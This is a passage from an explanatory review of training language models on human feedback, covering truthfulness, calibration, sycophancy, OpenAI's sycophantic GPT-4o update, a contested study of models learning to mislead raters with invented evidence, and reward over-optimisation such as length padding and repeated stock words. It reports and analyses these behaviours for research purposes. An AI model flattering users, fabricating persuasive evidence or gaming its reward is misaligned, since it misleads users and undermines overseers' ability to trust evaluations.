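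Workers clearly preferred the assistants trained with weekly feedback to those trained only on the first two sets. But the weekly assistants had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two assistants with identical settings, one on the 44,000 early comparisons and the other on 44,000 drawn equally from all three sets. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three sets.

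This is good evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than older ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the second assistant's data came from best-of-n selection, which also produces better replies than the starting model. Bai and colleagues think the workers' judgments probably improved during the project too.

### How good were the assistants?

The researchers also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, and asked workers to compare the writers' replies with the assistant's. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies about 56% of the time, and those of a version trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

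The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. Many of the questions were easy, and for each one the researchers used their own reward model to pick a typical reply out of 17. Some errors were also hard to see. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant gave a plausible history with subtle mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to find. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, even though the links were easy to check. The larger models improved on TruthfulQA, but the researchers did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

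On standard tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion, the effect of feedback depended on the model's size. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. Smaller models got worse. This may be because almost all the comparisons involved replies from the largest model, so they suited smaller models less well.

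The gains in large models seem to conflict with InstructGPT's losses. Differences between the tests can explain at most part of this. The two teams used mostly different tests, and Anthropic's included neither translation nor DROP, but both used HellaSwag, where feedback alone lowered OpenAI's score and raised Anthropic's. Neither paper resolves the conflict.

Feedback on ordinary conversations also helped larger models write correct programs more often. The researchers took models trained on Python code and trained them further with the usual conversational feedback, which contained almost no code. However, giving the original code model a prompt with a couple of examples worked slightly better than the feedback training.

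### Better than what?

AWS says that feedback significantly improves a model over its initial state. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on which model counts as the initial state. On the same tasks, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but about twice as often as the model that had only imitated people's answers.

The best way to measure what human judgments added is to compare the trained model with the same model just before training on those judgments began. Comparing it with the pretrained model is reasonable for deciding whether all the later training was worthwhile, but the difference also includes the gains from imitation. A pretrained model with a good prompt is a stricter baseline because it shows how much the model could already do.

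By that standard, feedback most improved the overall appeal of the answers. It also made summaries more complete and somewhat more accurate, and made answers on TruthfulQA more informative. Imitation had already taught the model to behave like an assistant, and had done more than feedback to prevent invented content.

OpenAI describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into pretraining. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which may fit this view. Small adjustments should produce this pattern, since a change twice as large should double the increase in reward but quadruple the divergence. They tentatively suggest that in this range the model may only be concentrating on things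 it could already do.

The stages are still worth measuring separately in newer models. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3's poems, for example, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety. A study that compared only the pretrained and final models could have blamed training on preferences for all of it. (This concerns variety, so it can't tell us which stage made the poems better.)

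Baseline models unaffected by human feedback have also become harder to find. InstructGPT's imitation stage used answers that people had written, but developers now often fine-tune on answers from other AI models, many of which were trained on human preferences. A model fine-tuned this way can pick up the effects of feedback by imitation before anyone has judged its own answers.

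## Does human feedback make answers more truthful?

Raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts could check each summary against the post. But assistants often answer questions without a source text that raters can consult. A rater who reads that someone was born in 1951 may know whether this is right, look it up, or go by how the answer sounds.

Human feedback can make answers more truthful when raters can tell true answers from false ones, but when they can't, the same training can favour confident, flattering or persuasive answers. Some of the clearest gains in factual accuracy come from experiments that used programs to check the facts and didn't use human preferences.

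### Knowing, stating, admitting and solving

People use "accurate" for at least four abilities: knowing a fact, stating it, admitting when one doesn't know it, and solving a problem. A model may have learned that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris but fail to say so when asked, for instance because the user has just suggested Vienna. If it hasn't learned where he was born, it can admit that or make up a city. Other questions, such as what 1241 times 123 is, require the model to work out the answer instead of recalling it.

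Human feedback does little to fill gaps in what a model knows, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. These gaps can be large. Kalai and colleagues reason that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Feedback is better suited to getting a model to state what it has already learned. Web text contains both the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and its refutation, so a model can write either. Raters who know the myth is false will pick the refutation. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model answers, and InstructGPT's higher scores on TruthfulQA are the same kind of improvement.

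Raters can also reward a model for admitting uncertainty, but only if they recognize that the confident alternative is made up. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this bias. When raters judge answers to problems, much depends on whether they have the solution, because without it a neat argument may convince them of a wrong result.

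### Errors that raters miss

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what raters notice. Suppose they compare a truthful but hedged answer with a confident false one. They notice the error with probability d, and then choose the truthful answer. When they miss it, they choose the confident answer 70% of the time. This gives:

P(truthful answer preferred) = d + 0.3 · (1 − d)

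If raters catch half of the errors, the truthful answer wins 65% of comparisons. If they catch one in ten, it wins only 37%, and the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. Each answer wins half of the comparisons when raters catch 2/7 of the errors, or about 29%.

Reinforcement learning can magnify the bias. If the truthful answer wins 37% of its comparisons with the false one, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward 0.53 lower. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then make the truthful answer about 200 times less likely, relative to the false one, than before training. More comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help, because the raters would keep missing the same errors.

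### Training on checked facts

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography written by a model. The researchers therefore used programs to do the checking. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and answer six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, six times per question. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The researchers then paired the texts, treated the one with the larger share of supported claims as the better one, and trained the Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

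A second version scored claims without using Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and a model answered it 20 times. The claim's truth score was the share of the most common answer. If the model answered "Paris" 18 times out of 20 when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born, the claim about his birthplace would score 0.9.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims that versions of Llama 2 made per text about people and conditions that were not in the training data.

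| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Preferences based on the model's own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In biographies, Meta's chat model made the most correct claims and also the most wrong ones. About 25.2% of its claims were wrong, compared with 10.5% for a model trained on Wikipedia-based preferences. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Tian and colleagues trained and tested their model on biographies and medical answers, while Meta trained its model for general conversation. But factuality training also improved the chat model's biographies, where wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per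 biography and correct ones rose slightly. Its medical answers changed much less.

People confirmed the gains on an earlier Llama model. Given the relevant Wikipedia article, they judged 58% of claims in the biographies correct after fine-tuning alone and 85% after factuality training. The share judged correct in the medical answers rose from 66% to 84%.

The gain in accuracy probably came with a loss of naturalness, however. GPT-4 judged the factual version less conversational than the fine-tuned one in 31 of 40 cases for the first Llama and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

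These results are good evidence that training on preferences can make a model more factual, but no person chose between the answers, so the results are not evidence that people's ordinary preferences have this effect. The version that relied on the model's own consistency has a further weakness because, as *CalibraRL* (2026) notes, consistent answers are not necessarily correct. For example, a model that has thoroughly learned a myth may repeat it 20 times out of 20.

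Later methods judge smaller pieces of text. The better of two biographies may still contain errors, and ordinary DPO can make those errors more probable along with the rest of the text. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning methods from 2025 with a similar aim. FSPO rewards factual correctness at each step of an answer, while RLFH splits an answer into single statements and judges each one to produce a reward. According to the same paper, such approaches largely depend on outside knowledge to detect errors, so they work best on subjects whose facts are already documented.

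### Exam scores and confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability in exams comes mainly from pretraining. OpenAI also credits the training after pretraining with better results on measures of factuality. The two findings are compatible because multiple-choice exams mostly test a model's knowledge and reasoning, while a factuality test also depends on which of several possible claims the model states.

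GPT-4's confidence became less reliable after reinforcement learning. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning.

The training objectives help explain the change. Pretraining penalizes a model for assigning probabilities that are too high or too low. RLHF rewards it for producing the better answer. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3 on a certain kind of question, and A is right 70% of the time. If the average reward for A is one point higher than for B, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 chooses A with a probability of about 0.95. The model will probably give more right answers, since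 it now picks the likelier option more often, but its probabilities overstate how often A is correct. (This is again an invented example.)

Reinforcement learning can reverse the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning from automatic verdicts of right or wrong. The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence before it started a problem predicted whether it would solve it. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance, the original model scored 0.59, the imitating copy 0.53 and the reinforcement learning copy 0.32. The score of 0.32 means that the reinforcement learning copy tended to be more confident about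 problems it went on to fail than about those it solved.

Its confidence in finished solutions was much more useful. When the researchers kept only its most confident 10% of solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, average accuracy was 62.8%, up from 57.4% for a vote among all its solutions. The same filter lowered the imitating copy's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. The experiment used no human feedback, so it can't explain what happened to GPT-4, but it shows that confidence can get worse at one stage of an answer and remain informative at another.

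### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that models keep guessing partly because the usual tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guessed a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would outscore a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

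"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented content.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average:

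p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80% confidence would lose one point on average by answering and should output "I don't know" instead.

The argument shows what a good test-taker would do, but not how strongly tests shape the models that developers release. Training experiments support it more directly. *KARL* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that rewarding a model only for whether its answers are right tends to make it more confident and less willing to abstain. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives different rewards for correct answers, false answers and admissions of uncertainty. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* reports that this method significantly reduced hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

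A model can also abstain too often. *KARL* finds that methods that explicitly teach abstention make models refuse too many questions and lower overall accuracy. If a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" 0.6 and a wrong answer 0, a model would score highest by abstaining whenever it was less than 60% sure, even where users would have welcomed a likely answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

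Kalai and colleagues write about tests, but raters can also encourage guessing. A rater who doesn't know someone's birthday may well choose an answer that gives a date over one that says "I don't know", because the date seems more helpful.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

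Many assistants also backed down when users challenged their answers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Assistants often repeat a user's mistake even when they can give the correct answer. Researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, for example by discussing a John Donne poem as the work of Sylvia Plath.

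To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from data Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic's assistant. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

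A harder test used 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with well-written answers that agreed, each picked by a reward model from 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the most difficult misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters working without the internet also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

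Human feedback is probably only part of the cause of sycophancy. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. During that training, it became more likely to adjust its own feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-n selection instead, assistants repeated users' mistakes less often. They also made the reward model favour truthful answers more by adding a request for them to the conversation it scored.

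These assistants are several generations old, and researchers have since studied subtler forms of the behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one test of how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure, and another for excessive validation of how users like to see themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) still calls sycophancy pervasive among leading models. It also cites studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better, were more willing to use the sycophantic models again, and considered those models less biased. If these findings hold, users' ratings will not correct sycophancy and may well reinforce it.

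An agreeable tone may be a risk. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper entitled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a model trained to resist users may lose some of its ability to revise its answers for good reasons. An assistant should give up a wrong answer when the user supplies the right one.

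### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

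OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

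OpenAI released the update after automatic tests gave good results and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call", and said it would add such tests and treat problems like this as grounds for blocking a release.

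This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it leaves out how much each change contributed, but it shows that the problem can reach a widely used product. The model was flattering the same people who gave the feedback, so their ratings are weaker evidence of truth than those of an outside rater with time to check.

### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether raters become easier to fool after a model is trained on human feedback. In a reading test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide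 whether a program was correct, and could run it.

The researchers trained the reading model with PPO on two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had no such data for programming, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs.

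| Test | Change in answers accepted | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters accepted more of the models' answers after training, although hardly more of the answers were correct. In the first row of the table, the raters' final error rate was above 50%. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless.

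The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could still pass every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and raters were misled far less often.

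In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading test. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have recognized a correct answer. In a rerun, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

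Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer Llama and added some written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information in the original experiment was deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents. The original paper doesn't mention this choice.

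People who had the passage available did accept many more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that. But the training conditions left persuasion as almost the only way to earn a higher reward, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary feedback training. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions, though how much this mattered is less clear. The rerun covered only one of the three tests and used no human raters. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

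### When better ratings mean more truth

The share of answers that raters accept depends on the share that are correct (c), how often raters accept correct answers (h), and how often they accept wrong ones (f).

share accepted = c · h + (1 − c) · f

If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they will accept 60% of all answers. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, they will accept 72.5% of all answers, even though the model gives no more correct answers than before. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether a rise in rated accuracy means that more answers are correct.

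Developers can check whether feedback makes answers more truthful by including questions with known answers in the raters' work before and after training. Raters need the evidence, such as the full passage or a reliable reference, and enough time to use it. For longer answers, it also helps to count correct claims, wrong claims and admissions of uncertainty separately. A model can make fewer errors by saying very little, or it can add errors along with useful facts, as Meta's chat model did in its biographies.

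## When does a higher score stop meaning a better output?

Stiennon and colleagues tested how much they could train their summarizing model for a higher score before its summaries got worse. They trained several models against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and raters compared the results with the Reddit users' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, they fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually they got worse as their scores rose. One model reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, while the two models the researchers finally used stopped at 14 and 18.

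Over-optimisation is researchers' term for pushing the reward model's score higher after people's ratings of the output have stopped improving. It also happens with metrics that aren't learned. When Stiennon and colleagues picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model.

### Why quality can fall

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including the ones that the reward model scored too high by mistake.

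Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from best-of-n selection. They asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and had a small reward model pick the best answer. Out of 10 answers it picked "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. Out of 100 it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. (A single question is noisy, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about potholes that the large model scored slightly above the sponge.)

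Random errors alone would inflate high scores without making the outputs worse. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally. We should then expect an output that scores two points above average to be only one point better than average. But a higher-scoring output is still likely to be better.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as outputs become more unusual. For example, longer answers may usually be better within the ordinary range, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Training then produces answers longer than almost any in the comparisons. At that point extra length no longer helps, but it still earns reward. Gao and colleagues think errors like this cause most of the decline.

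### The shape of the curve

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues simulated the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

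The gold reward followed a different formula for each method. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average gold reward is zero:

best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

A higher α means quality rises faster at first, and a higher β means over-optimisation sets in sooner. The researchers found these formulas by trial, not from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because it makes the curve infinitely steep there.

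Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, and the small reward model's score is 1.2 times d. These numbers are invented, but the small models' scores did rise roughly in proportion to d. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, and we can use this to calculate how many answers each distance requires.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Reward model's score | Gold reward |
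|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

The slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better results than choosing from 6, although the reward model's score is three times as high.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7 or a KL divergence of 7.4. Reinforcement learning generally moves a model much further than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same reward model score, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked higher.

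Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward.

The simulation covers only the gap between the reward model and the raters. Raters can also choose answers that merely look right, as the students did with faulty programs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves this out.

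### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and move it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

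Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow:

best possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

If K is well below log M, the model underuses the comparisons. If K is well above log M, the extra movement leads to over-optimisation instead of better answers. The formula also implies that returns diminish quickly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the best possible gain by only about 41%.

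They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the results far better than M or its square root, though for the smallest reward models it was hardly better than log M. The test used neither human raters nor reinforcement learning, so this formula alone isn't enough for developers to set their limits.

### Longer answers

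Length is the best-documented shortcut to a higher score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. They sorted answers from before and after training into narrow length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any gain beyond that came from the answers getting longer.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges then compared both kinds of trained model with the fine-tuned model that training started from.

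| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after PPO with reward model | Wins after PPO with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human choices | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, readers' votes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, automatically made pairs | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On web questions, only about 2% of the reward gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. This figure is rough because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. But even with a stronger KL penalty, which made length change less, only 15% of the gain came from anything other than length.

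The longer answers may still have been better, since they may have contained more useful information. The length reward also did more than add words. On web questions, its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from ordinary PPO, but won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model gave 141 tokens and won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead. However, the AI judges may have favoured length, and no people rated the answers.

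Removing the bias from the reward model was difficult. When the researchers balanced the web comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. It had apparently learned little about these answers besides their length.

Later evaluations correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a baseline, and models could raise their win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction is imperfect, since *Following Length Constraints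 in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

Correcting for length during training is less promising. In the experiments on DPO and related methods, it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such fixes block only the shortcuts that designers anticipate.

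### Limiting how far the model moves

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty, though it can also limit real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, answers to web questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges preferred these shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO only 45% of the time.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without fixing the reward model itself.

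Developers can also loosen the penalty in stages, either by lowering β or by replacing the reference model after each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two on a summarization task. Lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference model worked best. According to the paper, a new reference keeps the model near the good outputs it found in the previous round, while a lower β only lets it move further from where it started.

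### Fresh judgments and several reward models

Collecting new judgments on the model's current outputs addresses the cause more directly. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward if each round worked as well as the first. In the invented example, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the original 1.36.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater and small models. In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same divergence, but a little over-optimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

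The choice of training data and starting policy made a large difference. Training the reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest judgments, or a sample of the same size, took less computation but was less effective. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was safer than continuing from the last policy, because a badly over-optimised policy usually failed to recover even with a better reward model, though each restart throws away the previous round's training.

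Another approach is to train several reward models and give a low reward when they disagree. Suppose three of them score the invented translation "It's pouring in Paris" at 4, 0.5 and −2. Using the lowest score removes the incentive to mention Paris. But if all three overrate long answers, even the lowest score will be too high.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier findings that combining reward models' scores cautiously can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the raters' choices are noisy. Reward models that differ from pretraining onwards work better together than those that differ only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied models share some faults. In Wolf and colleagues' test, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the lowest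 score worked almost as well as pooling all the judgments. Each additional model slows training because it has to score every output.

### What developers would see

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe over-optimisation in a recent model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and separately to write stories, using one based on readers' preferences. In both cases the reward kept rising while quality, as AI judges measured it on separate benchmarks, peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

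By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling replies had also become longer and more formulaic. Between the peak and the end, their score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while their score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. Here, too much training on human preferences mostly made the model's output less natural.

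To fix this, the researchers had another AI model read a sample of replies every five training steps and describe any bad habit that seemed to be earning reward. A judge then subtracted points from every reply that showed the habit. Final scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, higher than the peaks reached without penalties. The method can't prevent a habit that hasn't appeared yet, and the judge has to check every reply.

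They also retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 new pairs in which the losing reply showed one of these habits. Over-optimisation returned, mostly through different habits. This is weaker evidence against using fresh human judgments than it may seem, because the original reward model and the AI judge chose the winners of the new pairs, and no psychologist compared them.

The most reliable warning comes from having people compare outputs from successive versions of the model without knowing which is which. If the reward keeps rising but people stop preferring the newer version, further training against that reward model is probably wasted or harmful. These tests need many comparisons, because even with 400, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a true win rate of 52% would be hard to tell from no improvement. Developers can track average length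 and the most common opening words much more cheaply, and use them to decide when to pay for human ratings.

Developers don't need to find the exact peak. By Gao and colleagues' formulas, a model halfway to the peak, measured by d, already has 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-n selection and 85% with reinforcement learning. At twice the peak distance, the gain is zero with best-of-n selection and 61% of the maximum with reinforcement learning. It is therefore usually better to stop too early than too late.

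## Who should judge: experts, users, other models or automatic checks?

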